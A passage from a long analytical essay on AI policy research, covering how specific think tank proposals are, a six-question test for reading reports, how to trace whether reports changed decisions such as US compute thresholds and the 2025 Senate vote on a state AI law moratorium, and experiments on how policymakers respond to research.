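His complaint about who should act and when is fairer. Thurnherr and colleagues address government institutes and "public bodies". They name no official, propose no budget, and phrase most of their measures as things a government "could" do. The closest they come to a timetable is saying that some temporary support might help over the next two to four years. Much of this is because they were writing for several countries with different laws, but an official in any one of them would have to work out the missing details.

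Green-Lowe's model of a good policy paper is *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee of IAPS. He praised it for its budget, staffing estimate, choice of where to house the new office and step-by-step account of who would do what.

The memo asks Congress to fund an office in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. Developers of the most advanced models would have to report dangerous capabilities to the office, which would pass the information to agencies that could respond. The memo estimates an initial cost of $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report.

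They also follow an imaginary case through the system. A company discovers that its model can find and exploit software flaws on its own and tells the office. The office alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which confirms the problem and arranges to use the model to find flaws in critical systems so that their operators can fix them.

The case for choosing BIS is weaker than Green-Lowe suggests. The memo's first reason was that BIS already received such reports under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The memo warned that the next administration might overturn the order, and President Trump later repealed it, as a commenter pointed out under Green-Lowe's *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025). BIS still has expertise in AI hardware and contacts in the industry, but the repeal removed the main argument for the memo's most specific recommendation.

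Later events supported the memo's diagnosis of the problem. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, another think tank, described the government's scramble after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that could carry out large cyberattacks with little human help. The White House hastily set up a task force, and weeks later CISA still had no access to the model. However, an $8 million office might not have been enough to prevent the scramble.

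Joe O'Brien is an author of both the memo that Green-Lowe admired and the evaluations paper that he criticised, so a vague paper doesn't prove that its authors have nothing more specific to offer. The memo also condenses a longer research report, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes the same clearinghouse for the same kind of information. If the memo's authors had followed a strict rule of drafting first and researching later, they might have had less to put in it.

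### The eleven undrafted policies

Green-Lowe also listed eleven ideas that he thought researchers had discussed for years without anyone working out the details. He calls them "orphaned".

| Idea | What he said was missing |
|---|---|
| AI companies promise to share enormous profits | Wording for a company's charter |
| Competitors may agree on safety standards without breaching antitrust law | A waiver letter for the Justice Department to sign |
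| Strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were careful | A bill for each state |
| More visas for AI researchers | Who qualifies, and which official decides |
| Compulsory insurance for AI developers | Minimum cover, deductibles and exclusions |
| Public grants for safety research | How much money researchers could use well |
| An international hotline for AI emergencies | Who answers, and with what authority |
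| Monitoring of large computing clusters | Inspectors, penalties and the cost of new hardware |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Which types the US military could do without |
| Compliance with voluntary industry standards | Checklists, and agreements for companies to sign |
| Access to models for outside researchers | Who gets access, how much and on what conditions |

Some of these proposals had been at least partly drafted. Green-Lowe himself notes that a failed California bill would have made minor changes to liability law, and that Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill requiring some exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. He argued that such bills left the hardest details open.

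One commenter replied that a healthy field should propose many more policies than it drafts, because some promising ideas turn out to be impractical or harmful. He judged four of the eleven to be reliably good: the profit-sharing promise, the antitrust waiver, the hotline and the monitoring of computing clusters. He couldn't tell whether visas, insurance or limits on weapons would help or hurt. Visas might let in spies, for example, and insurance might encourage companies to take more risks. He wasn't a policy professional and called these judgments "hot-takes", but they show that some policies on the list are disputed as well as undrafted.

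Green-Lowe answered that he was happy for the field to have five or ten times as many ideas as drafts. He objected to it spending five or ten times as much time on ideas as on drafting, because having an idea should be quick and drafting is slow.

Drafting a bill can teach the drafters something new. When CAIP wrote its own model bill, officials and aides kept asking which department would run the proposed regulator, so CAIP's staff had to study how several departments worked. They learned from employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the agency didn't want to enforce safety rules. Green-Lowe doubts that they would have found this in a literature review. The staff concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office.

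### The case for abstract research

Green-Lowe accepts that a new field needs abstract research but thinks AI policy has had enough of it. His critics reply that nobody can tell in advance which concepts a later law will need. Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), gives two European examples. Decades of non-binding frameworks on data protection shaped the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The EU's AI Act drew on ethical principles from AI4People, a project Floridi led, and then from an official expert group he belonged to, so he is not a neutral judge of their influence. If he is right, though, documents at distance 4 supplied ideas for two major technology laws.

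These examples are also successes. Far more sets of principles were forgotten than became law, and a donor deciding what to fund can't know in advance which ones will become law.

A second reply is that early detail can be wrong. But a specific proposal can include a way to correct its details. CAIP's model bill identified the most advanced AI systems partly by the computing power used to train them, and critics told CAIP that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Green-Lowe replied that the bill would create an office to revise its technical thresholds, and that a law that protects people for a few years is better than none. The early-warning memo also suggests a threshold, of 10²⁶ calculations, and recommends that Congress give someone the power to change it.

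Critics have also questioned whether the field knows enough to recommend any policies. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had that doubt in 2021. Green-Lowe points out that by 2023 Muehlhauser tentatively favoured some policies, and argues that by 2025 being tentative was no longer justified.

To show why, he made a rough calculation. CAIP's proposals would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. A 0.1% chance of saving a billion lives, at a deliberately low $1 million per life, is worth $1 trillion. Green-Lowe assumed the 0.1%, but his conclusion would hold at a much lower probability, because at the same value per life, spending $1.06 billion would be worthwhile for about a one-in-a-million chance of preventing such a disaster.

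The calculation fails if a policy makes disaster more likely or causes other harms that Green-Lowe left out. Dean Ball takes very advanced AI seriously but fears that hasty laws would lock in the wrong approach. A commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argued that lobbying the Biden administration had turned Republicans against AI safety. Green-Lowe thought Republicans were less opposed than that, but agreed that advocates should have sought support from both parties. Finding out whether a policy would help or backfire takes research, and much of it would be at distance 3 or 4 on his scale. That is probably the best argument against cutting such research too far.

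The two sides are closer on timing. A commenter on the CeSIA post suggested that plans are mostly useful after a crisis has changed what is politically possible. The post's author partly agreed, but expected decision-makers in a crisis to choose plans from people they already trusted. According to Green-Lowe, CAIP had mainly been preparing for such a moment, by having a bill ready and making sure congressional offices knew about it. A concept paper that nobody has turned into a plan would be of little use in a crisis.

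### Reviews of many documents

Green-Lowe chose his examples himself, so they can't show how common vague papers are. Reviews that apply the same questions to many documents are better evidence of that, but most cover ethical guidelines, laws and public statements rather than think tank reports.

In the best-known early review, published in 2019, Jobin and colleagues collected 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI. Floridi cites it alongside a 2020 study by Hagendorff, which found that the most widely shared principles were also the most abstract, and that practical commitments were rare. People can easily agree that AI should be fair if nobody has to specify what a bank must do about its loan software.

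Floridi argues that the problem has since become worse. He calls it normative inflation: as governments issue more declarations without any means of enforcing them, each new one carries less weight. He proposes four signs that a non-binding document might lead somewhere:

- It has an expiry date or a scheduled review.
- It presents itself as a step towards a binding agreement, with a timetable.
- It gives particular duties to identifiable actors.
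- It requires some monitoring or reporting.

Floridi judges that the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi mostly fail this test. Among the prominent documents, he makes a possible exception only for the OECD's AI principles, which are part of an existing system in which countries review each other. He admits that a document can have all four features and still have no effect. The features are useful because a negotiator can check for them while the text is still a draft.

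In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws, company policies and declarations on how they dealt with 29 risks. A document got 0 for ignoring a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for including specific measures and 3 for backing those measures with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. After grouping the risks into eight areas, Franklin found no coverage in 58% of cases, only a mention in 30%, specific measures in 10% and enforcement in 2%.

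The method partly explains the low average. A law that handled one risk perfectly and reasonably left out the other 28 would score 3 for that risk but average only 0.10. The 30% of cases that got a bare mention are better evidence of vagueness, because in those cases someone raised a risk but proposed nothing specific about it. Franklin published the excerpts and reasons behind the scores, so others can challenge them.

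A review can also go wrong by searching for words instead of reading. The CeSIA post reported a search of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations discussion on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A commenter then had an AI model check each submission and found 108, or 7%, that raised the danger of people losing control of AI in some form. A second look at 64 submissions flagged by the post's own tool found about nine that described a threat to humanity's survival. The count therefore depends on whether the review is looking for a word, an extreme outcome or a broader concern.

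The same post gives a rare account of how a document came to be vague. Around ten civil society groups, most of which had publicly called for "red lines" that AI must not cross, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. It referred repeatedly to unacceptable risks but never named one, because the groups feared that officials who disagreed about a particular risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA argued for naming the risks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. Someone who read only the joint submission might have concluded that the groups had no definite views, when they had left them out on purpose.

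### Reports written with AI

Generative AI makes vague documents much easier to produce. *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis* (2026), a study of British think tanks, found that analysts welcomed the technology's current uses and were aware of its risks. They worried most that misuse would lower the quality of analysis, and therefore of the proposals based on it. Some were also concerned that think tanks lacked concrete policies on its use.

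Think tanks were already experimenting with AI two years earlier. *AI use in think tanks* (2024), from On Think Tanks, reports a survey of think tank communicators that the group WonkComms ran between February and April 2024. In March 2024 Safaei and Longo, in *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, tested whether AI could write plausible, persuasive and useful briefing notes, the short summaries that officials often rely on. Neither source shows how much of any published report came from a model.

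A long, fluent report used to be some evidence of care, because careless authors seldom put in the effort. Suppose half of all reports are careful, and that 90% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones are well written. A well-written report then has a 75% chance of being careful. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 90%, the chance falls to 51%, barely above the 50% for any report. These numbers are invented, but there is little doubt that the chance has fallen. Good writing still makes a report easier to use, but readers can no longer tell much from it about the quality of the underlying work.

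A report's length was never much help to busy readers. Green-Lowe estimates that a typical congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. The White House received 10,068 comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, far more than most offices could read without help. AI can help busy readers as well as writers, as the check of the UN submissions shows, though a summary of a generic report will also be generic.

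### A reading test

Readers need signs of quality that are harder to produce than fluent text. These six questions take a few minutes to apply to a report's main recommendation:

1. Who exactly should act?
2. What law or power would let them do it?
3. What would it cost?
4. Do the authors admit a drawback, or explain what they would give up?
5. Do they make a claim that could turn out to be false?
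6. Do they offer new evidence, such as data, interviews or a test?

Here is the test applied to the early-warning memo's proposal for an office in BIS and to a short paragraph by Thurnherr and colleagues that begins "Public bodies could also consider accreditation for third-party evaluators."

| Question | Early-warning office | Accreditation of evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Named actor | Yes: Congress and BIS | No: "public bodies" |
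| Legal authority | Yes: a new law, plus existing powers to hire staff quickly | No |
| Cost | Yes: $8 million a year | No |
| Trade-off admitted | Partly: it compares four possible homes, but gives a drawback for only one | Partly: a footnote explains why accreditation need not reduce the number of evaluators |
| Claim that could prove false | Yes: 100 to 1,000 reports a year, at first mostly from 5 to 10 companies | No: accreditation "could improve" quality |
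| New evidence | No: it adapts existing practice in cybersecurity | No |

The answer is clearly yes to four of the questions for the memo, and to none for the accreditation paragraph. The paragraph's reasoning is also partly circular, since one reason given for setting out a path to accreditation is that it would make accreditation easier to get. Other parts of the same paper would do better, especially its three worked cases, so it is fairer to test a report's most important recommendation than its weakest paragraph. The test is also unsuitable for papers that make no recommendations. A good forecast might fail the first three questions and still be worth reading for its answers to the last two.

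The test checks whether a proposal is specific, and a specific proposal can still be wrong. The memo passes because it names an actor, even though the main reason for choosing that actor no longer applies. A clearer example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams. The aim is to prevent swarms of small drones that kill people while still allowing larger weapons that destroy tanks. A weight limit is precise and easy to check, but Green-Lowe suspects that the figure comes from an 1868 declaration about exploding musket balls. He objects that someone might build a 300-gram weapon for use against people, but the ban would already cover that. His objection would work for a 500-gram weapon, which the ban would allow.

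AI can also invent specific details, and a model given these six questions could easily supply an agency, a statute and a budget for any idea, so readers should check at least one answer. The quickest check is often to ask the named agency whether it has the power to do the job and would be willing to, as CAIP's staff did with NIST.

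## Tracing whether a report changed a decision

A report can name the right agency, law and budget and still change nothing, because the people with power didn't read it or had already made up their minds. Finding out whether it changed a decision requires tracing it from publication to that decision. Many organisations give their own account of this in a yearly report intended for donors.

### What impact reports count

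GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 28 publications and eight other outputs for the year, with one title on both lists. Applications for its three-month fellowships nearly doubled to 18,000, and its spending nearly doubled to $11.9 million. The director's opening letter gives the number of fellows as 74, while the training chapter gives 81, and the report does not explain the difference.

GovAI says less about how decision-makers use its work. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, writes that researchers handled "a growing number of requests for expert input" from companies and governments, but gives no figure. Other claims are easier to check. Markus Anderljung, who directs GovAI's policy and research work, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. GovAI also lent staff to a British ministry and to the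 OECD. It doesn't name a decision that its work changed. That is honest, because such an effect would be hard to establish, but a donor learns only how busy GovAI was and how close it got to people in power.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, makes stronger claims in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It says it became the "go-to advisor" during a fight over state AI laws and that its memos circulated widely. It also reports that its director gave legal advice to the European AI Office on the code of practice that Anderljung helped to draft, so two organisations present their work on the same code as an achievement.

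LawAI's easiest claim to check is about California. In April 2025 it sent comments on a draft report by a state working group on advanced AI, recommended substantive changes, and said it was "satisfied" with the final version in June. LawAI doesn't publish a comparison of the draft, its comments and the final report, but a reader could make one to see which suggestions went in. Even a close match wouldn't show whether other people had asked for the same changes.

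ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* claims that the group's work "led to" a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. Anyone can confirm that the hearings took place, but someone would have to ask the committee members to find out why they held them.

### What a citation records

Citation tracking relies less on an organisation's own account of its influence. Overton, a commercial database, collects documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks. Its software extracts the references in each document and matches them to research papers and other policy documents. A user can then look up a think tank's report and see who cited it. Statutes rarely cite research, so the useful citations are mostly in committee reports, hearing records and the papers that agencies publish to explain a rule.

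The raw count means little until the citations are sorted. Overton also covers think tanks, so a report's ten citations could all come from other think tanks. A government paper that rejects a recommendation adds as much to the count as one that adopts it.

A legislator can also cite an analysis approvingly after having already decided. On 30 June 2025, Senators Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey attacked a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The release announcing their amendment, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, quotes a LawAI analysis at length, alongside statements from more than twenty other sources. Both senators already opposed the moratorium, so they were using the analysis to persuade colleagues.

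Private advice can influence a decision without being cited. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which RAND staff reportedly helped to draft, has no footnotes crediting them. Citation counts will therefore tend to underrate organisations that officials consult in private and overrate those whose work is convenient to quote.

### Process tracing

An experiment can compare officials who received a briefing with officials who didn't, but a particular Senate vote happens only once. Process tracing, a method from political science, is designed for such single events. The researcher lists every plausible cause of the decision, works out what evidence each would have left behind, and looks for evidence that fits one cause better than the others.

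Some evidence can rule out a cause but can't confirm it. If a think tank published its report after a decision, the published report can't have caused the decision. But publishing earlier proves very little, since hundreds of other documents also appeared earlier. Other evidence can nearly confirm a cause. An email in which an official asks a colleague to paste a report's paragraph into a bill would be close to proof, but the absence of such an email proves little, since few become public.

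Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this exact. Suppose a researcher starts by thinking there is a 0.3 chance that a report mattered, and then finds such an email. The researcher judges that the chance of finding one was 0.4 if the report mattered and 0.05 if it didn't. The new probability is

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.155 ≈ 0.77

The email is strong evidence that the report mattered, because it was eight times as likely if the report mattered as if it did not. If a search finds no email, the probability that the report mattered falls only to 0.21.

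Now suppose the researcher finds only that the law matches a recommendation in the report, and that many other people recommended the same thing. The probability of finding this might be 0.6 if the report mattered and 0.4 if it didn't, which would raise the probability that the report mattered only from 0.3 to 0.39. Impact reports often rely on this kind of evidence.

Researchers should also count each piece of evidence only once. If two newspapers describe the same email and a researcher counts their articles as separate evidence, the probability rises to 0.96 even though the second article adds nothing new.

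### Training compute as a legal threshold

Several governments decide which AI models need extra oversight partly by their training compute, the total number of mathematical operations used to train them. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as an example. Anderljung was the paper's lead author, and his co-authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

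| Date | Document | Threshold (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | 10²⁶, as an example |
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data |
| August 2024 (in force) | EU AI Act | 10²⁵ |
| September 2025 (signed) | California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ |

The paper came before all three legal texts, so it passes the simplest test. The matching number is weaker evidence than it looks, because an official who wanted a round number just above existing models could easily have chosen 10²⁶ without reading the paper. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places 10²⁵ at the level of the most advanced models and 10²⁶ above that level.

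The boldest claim about a think tank's influence on the order comes from a hostile source, the Senate Commerce Committee's letter to RAND. The letter cites Politico's report that RAND staff were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the compute threshold and requires developers of models above it to report their safety tests. It adds that the order adopted all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made in testimony to Congress.

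The first point is stronger evidence than the second, because staff who drafted Section 4 could have written the threshold themselves, whereas six matching recommendations might only mean that RAND and the White House agreed. RAND told Fox News that its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had "no role" in crafting the order, but his staff could still have had one. The drafts would probably settle the matter by showing whether the threshold appeared in RAND's text before the government's.

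There were other possible causes. The White House had its own AI specialists, including Ben Buchanan. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes his ties to CSET. Companies also contributed to the idea, since some of their employees co-wrote the July paper. And compute is an obvious thing to regulate, because it is easier to measure than a model's danger.

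The EU's threshold is ten times lower, which counts against the idea that its negotiators simply copied the paper or the American order. Article 51(2) of the Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, and their developers face stricter duties (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). The paper may still have helped make compute thresholds respectable in Europe, but the EU's use of one isn't enough to show that it did.

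The evidence is much better for the last step, from the order to California's law. The order measures compute in "integer or floating-point operations", and SB 53 uses the same unusual phrase. The July paper refers only to floating-point operations, so a drafter who started from it would have had little reason to add integers. California's legislators had already used the phrase in SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, so the most likely route is from the order to SB 1047 and then to SB 53.

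LawAI can only have contributed to the later laws. It features *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* among its 2025 publications, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) still cited that paper as forthcoming in July 2024, after the EU had adopted its Act. The California working group that LawAI advised may also have influenced SB 53. According to Project Liberty, the law reflected many of the group's recommendations. Encode, an advocacy group, says it formally sponsored SB 53 and helped pass it, but doesn't claim credit for the threshold.

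People who support compute thresholds regard them as an easy first filter. Developers plan the compute for a large training run in advance, so they know beforehand whether a rule will apply. Critics object that compute is a poor measure of capability, since better data and more efficient methods let developers build a more capable model with the same compute. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledged much of this in 2023. It warned that someone could further train an openly released model that was below the threshold, and it suggested that the threshold could fall over time according to a formula, which none of the three legal texts adopted.

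In its letter, the Commerce Committee makes a different objection, that large technology companies with ties to RAND benefited from the order. President Trump withdrew the order early in 2025 (AEI, *2025 Tech Year in Review*, 2025), ending its reporting rule after less than 15 months, but the order's definition of compute remains in California law.

### The Senate vote on state AI laws

The moratorium that Cantwell and Markey attacked began as a think tank's idea. The R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* reports that Adam Thierer, a senior fellow there, proposed it in a 2024 post. Thierer (2025) recommended it to a House working group on 3 April in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. In May the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium.

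The path from a blog post to a chamber of Congress was short, and the order of events suggests that R Street influenced the idea. But the proposal also had powerful backers. Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called it the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and two White House advisers supported it. Thierer probably designed the proposal, and these backers probably supplied much of the political pressure to pass it.

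The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, so removing the provision needed four Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported on 27 June that most Democrats seemed to support removing it and that the Republicans Josh Hawley and Rand Paul also opposed the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the next most likely Republican to join them. But on 29 June she agreed a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate. It cut the moratorium to five years and appeared to exempt laws on child safety and artists' voices and likenesses.

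LawAI published its analysis at 9:55 that evening. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, pointed out that the new text exempted these laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists, would probably fail that test because AI companies bear almost all of its burden. It was unclear whether the condition applied to every law on the list or just to the last item, common law. Arnold and Bullock thought a comma before the condition strongly suggested that it applied to them all.

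The next day went roughly as follows, mostly from the account by Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*:

- At 8 am Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, told the podcaster Steve Bannon that the compromise was worse than the original. They spent the day urging Bannon's audience to call senators.
- After Davis's first appearance on the show, Bannon spoke to Blackburn and offered his audience's support if she left the deal.
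- Around 6 pm Bannon announced that she had, and at 8 pm she confirmed it.
- At 9 pm she filed an amendment to remove the moratorium, with Cantwell as co-sponsor.
- Around 4 am on Tuesday the Senate passed it by 99 votes to 1.

Blackburn's own explanation was that the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Axios, 2025). That fits the legal analysis and the other explanations equally well, because everyone who lobbied her that day used similar arguments.

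The two main accounts differ on what changed Blackburn's mind. Republican staffers and conservative lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the reversal. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which had no obvious reason to flatter Bannon, endorsed the pair's version. But Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes her reversal to a letter from 130 organisations about the burden clause, and reports that she walked away when Cruz refused to remove the clause.

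If IAPP is right, this detail suggests that the clause's wording mattered. A senator worried about the clause would naturally ask for its removal, but one who only wanted to placate angry callers had little reason to negotiate over it first.

LawAI's reading of the clause reached other campaigners and probably senators, but no public document shows that Blackburn or her staff relied on it. Arnold and Bullock had warned that the clause might apply to general laws "such as facial recognition laws or data protection laws". In the Senate Commerce Committee's release, the National Women's Law Center Action Fund gives the same warning in the same nine words. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that advocacy groups passed LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders on Monday.

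Other lawyers would probably have found the same problem by Monday afternoon, since unions and consumer groups were reading the new text too. LawAI probably helped by finding it hours earlier and explaining it in a form others could reuse. A few hours mattered more here than in most policy debates, because this one lasted about a day.

Blackburn's switch also wasn't enough on its own. With Hawley, Paul and a united Democratic side, she brought the opposition to 50 votes, one short of a majority, and Susan Collins of Maine supplied the 51st. President Trump never made a rumoured statement in favour of the compromise, perhaps because Davis had been urging Trump's team to stay out of it. Most Republicans, including Cruz, then voted to remove a provision that was about to lose anyway, so the 99–1 result exaggerates how much opposition there had been.

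Whether the result was good depends on what people wanted from it. Supporters of state regulation kept the states free to act, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most advanced AI models. In the Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), supporters of the moratorium said companies would now face a patchwork of state rules while competing with China. They also disputed the legal argument about the comma, which no court will ever decide. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the new text simply added specific examples of exempt laws.

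The reversal also had drawbacks for the winners. IAPP reported that it annoyed leaders of both commerce committees and made Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act much less likely to advance. The conflict continued. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes the failure of a second attempt at preemption, in that year's defence bill. In December 2025, President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws.

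Transformer doubted that the first vote was much of a victory for AI safety groups in particular. Blackburn had accepted the moratorium when she thought it exempted laws about children and artists. Transformer's editor guessed that a moratorium that blocked only rules about extreme risks would have passed.

### When several groups claim one result

Many organisations have published accounts of their part in the vote. They include Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Advocacy with an Impact* (2025), and Demand Progress and Issue One, which both campaign on many subjects besides AI.

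| Who | Claim | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | It "led the campaign" | On the day of the vote, it said it had "helped to organize" the coalitions |
| Encode | It "built and still run[s]" the coalition | Demand Progress also claims to have led one |
| Demand Progress | It led more than 140 groups, and its campaigns drove over 100,000 people to warn Congress | The groups probably overlap with the 130 that others describe |
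| Issue One | It mobilised over 60,000 people and helped unite more than 30 groups | The figures measure effort |
| LawAI | It was a "go-to advisor" and briefed congressional staff | Outsiders can read the memos but not the briefings |
| Bannon and Davis | 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with senators | Blackburn's office denies that Bannon persuaded her |

Different accounts sometimes credit the same work to different people or groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it gathered over 25,000 signatures, but MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption* had announced them as a joint effort with Accountable Tech and Public Citizen. Americans for Responsible Innovation also says it coordinated a letter from 260 state lawmakers, which Encode described at the time as led by two of the lawmakers. Both descriptions of the letter could be true, since a politician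 can lead a letter while an advocacy group handles the emails.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also claims that the moratorium "likely would have passed" without its work and that of other advocacy groups. This is plausible for the groups' combined work, because observers on Monday morning thought the moratorium had the votes. It doesn't follow that the moratorium would have passed if any one group had done nothing.

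In an invented version of the campaign, winning required a legal analysis and calls from at least one of two groups. The analysts did their work and both groups made calls. The campaign would have lost without the analysis, so the analysts can claim the whole victory. It would still have won if only one group had called, so each group had a counterfactual impact of zero, even though the campaign would have lost if neither had called.

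One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It is calculated by taking every order in which the three could join and, for each order, crediting whoever turns defeat into victory. The analysts are decisive in four of the six orders and each phone campaign in one, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to one victory.

Impact reports don't divide credit like this, so a donor who adds up the claims in them will count the same victory several times. Using the Shapley value to fix this would require knowing which combinations of groups would have won, and nobody knows that for the 2025 vote. A more modest improvement would be for the main groups to publish one joint account of who did what and when.

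### Missing failures

Neither GovAI nor LawAI lists a failure in its 2025 report. LawAI's report does mention one memo that apparently had little effect. The memo argued that the moratorium raised significant problems under the Byrd Rule, which keeps material with little bearing on the budget out of budget bills. The moratorium reached the Senate floor anyway, which LawAI's report does not mention.

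An early-2025 page listing a selection of Encode's work included co-sponsoring SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. The bill isn't among the "Recent wins" on Encode's 2026 page. A list of wins can fairly leave out a loss, but this loss contributed to the later win, because after the veto Newsom set up the working group whose report shaped SB 53. Readers who see only the win miss what may be the most useful lesson in Encode's record, that a failed bill can help bring about a successful one.

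Groups can also report a defeat as a partial victory. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported the moratorium, says it "pursued and won House passage" of the ban, then concedes that this version did not become law. Its account of the House vote and its opponents' account of the Senate vote are both true, so counting claimed wins would credit both sides.

Organisations have understandable reasons to omit failures. Reports help to raise money, and naming an official who rejected advice could end a useful relationship. Many failures also have no date, because nobody announces that an agency has ignored a report, and someone may still use it later.

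The effect on the record is large. Imagine 50 groups that each support ten proposals a year, and suppose every proposal has a 10% chance of becoming law whatever the groups do. The chance that a group has at least one success to report is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

About 33 of the 50 groups could therefore truthfully list a law they had supported, although none of them had any influence. If they leave out the other proposals they supported, their reports will look much like those of a group that changed a decision.

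To correct this, organisations could publish a list at the start of each year of the decisions they hope to influence, and report on every one at the end of the year. GovAI and LawAI already do something similar for their own growth. GovAI's report sets targets for 2026 of around 100 fellows and a research team 25% to 50% larger, and LawAI expects its staff to grow by half. Donors can check those numbers next year, but neither organisation names a policy decision it expects to change.

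## Experiments on how policymakers respond to research

An experiment can give research to some policymakers, chosen at random, and withhold it from others. Random choice makes the two groups similar on average in party, age and interest in the subject, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the research or the way they received it. No such comparison is possible for the Senate's moratorium vote, which can't be rerun without one organisation's work.

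The experiments differ most in what counts as a response. Some researchers record whether an official clicks on a link, while others wait up to two years to see whether a town has changed its policy.

### Emails about AI policy

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, report the experiment closest to the work of AI think tanks. In late 2021 the two political scientists worked with a leading AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office got one of six emails, which contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, background on the think tank. Each kind of email had one version about technological competition and one about ethics. The competition story was about rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested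 because of facial recognition software.

An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked through to the material, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories work as well as expertise, even on a technical subject. Ethical themes did as well as economic ones. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

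Both percentages are relative to the control group, so the actual increase depends on how many offices would have engaged anyway. If 5 in 100 control offices engaged, a 34% increase would mean fewer than 7 in 100. Engagement with similar emails is often low. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* describes five science emails that researchers sent to about 3,000 state legislators in summer 2020, and 46% of the legislators opened none of them.

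The later article *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes stories as at least as "persuasive" as expert information. But a click shows curiosity, and the person who clicks may still disagree with what they read. The control email linked only to the think tank's website, while the others offered a particular story or fact sheet, so some of the increase in clicks may have come from offering something more interesting to click on.

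A story can get attention and still reduce support for a policy. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. In an online experiment with 496 participants, Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) tested messages about areas with few shops selling fresh food. A map of these areas seemed to affect legislators' responses only when it came with a story about an individual, not one about a community.

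### What officials believe after seeing a study

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, measured the beliefs of 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 Brazilian municipalities. Each official estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their municipality. The researchers then offered each official the result of a real study from Jamaica, Colombia, Michigan or the United States as a whole. Officials could pay with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and on average they were willing to give up tickets worth roughly $36. Some officials got the result free, so the findings don't depend only on people keen enough to pay.

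After seeing a result, officials moved their own estimates about a third of the way towards it on average. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials gave extra weight to results that confirmed what they already thought.

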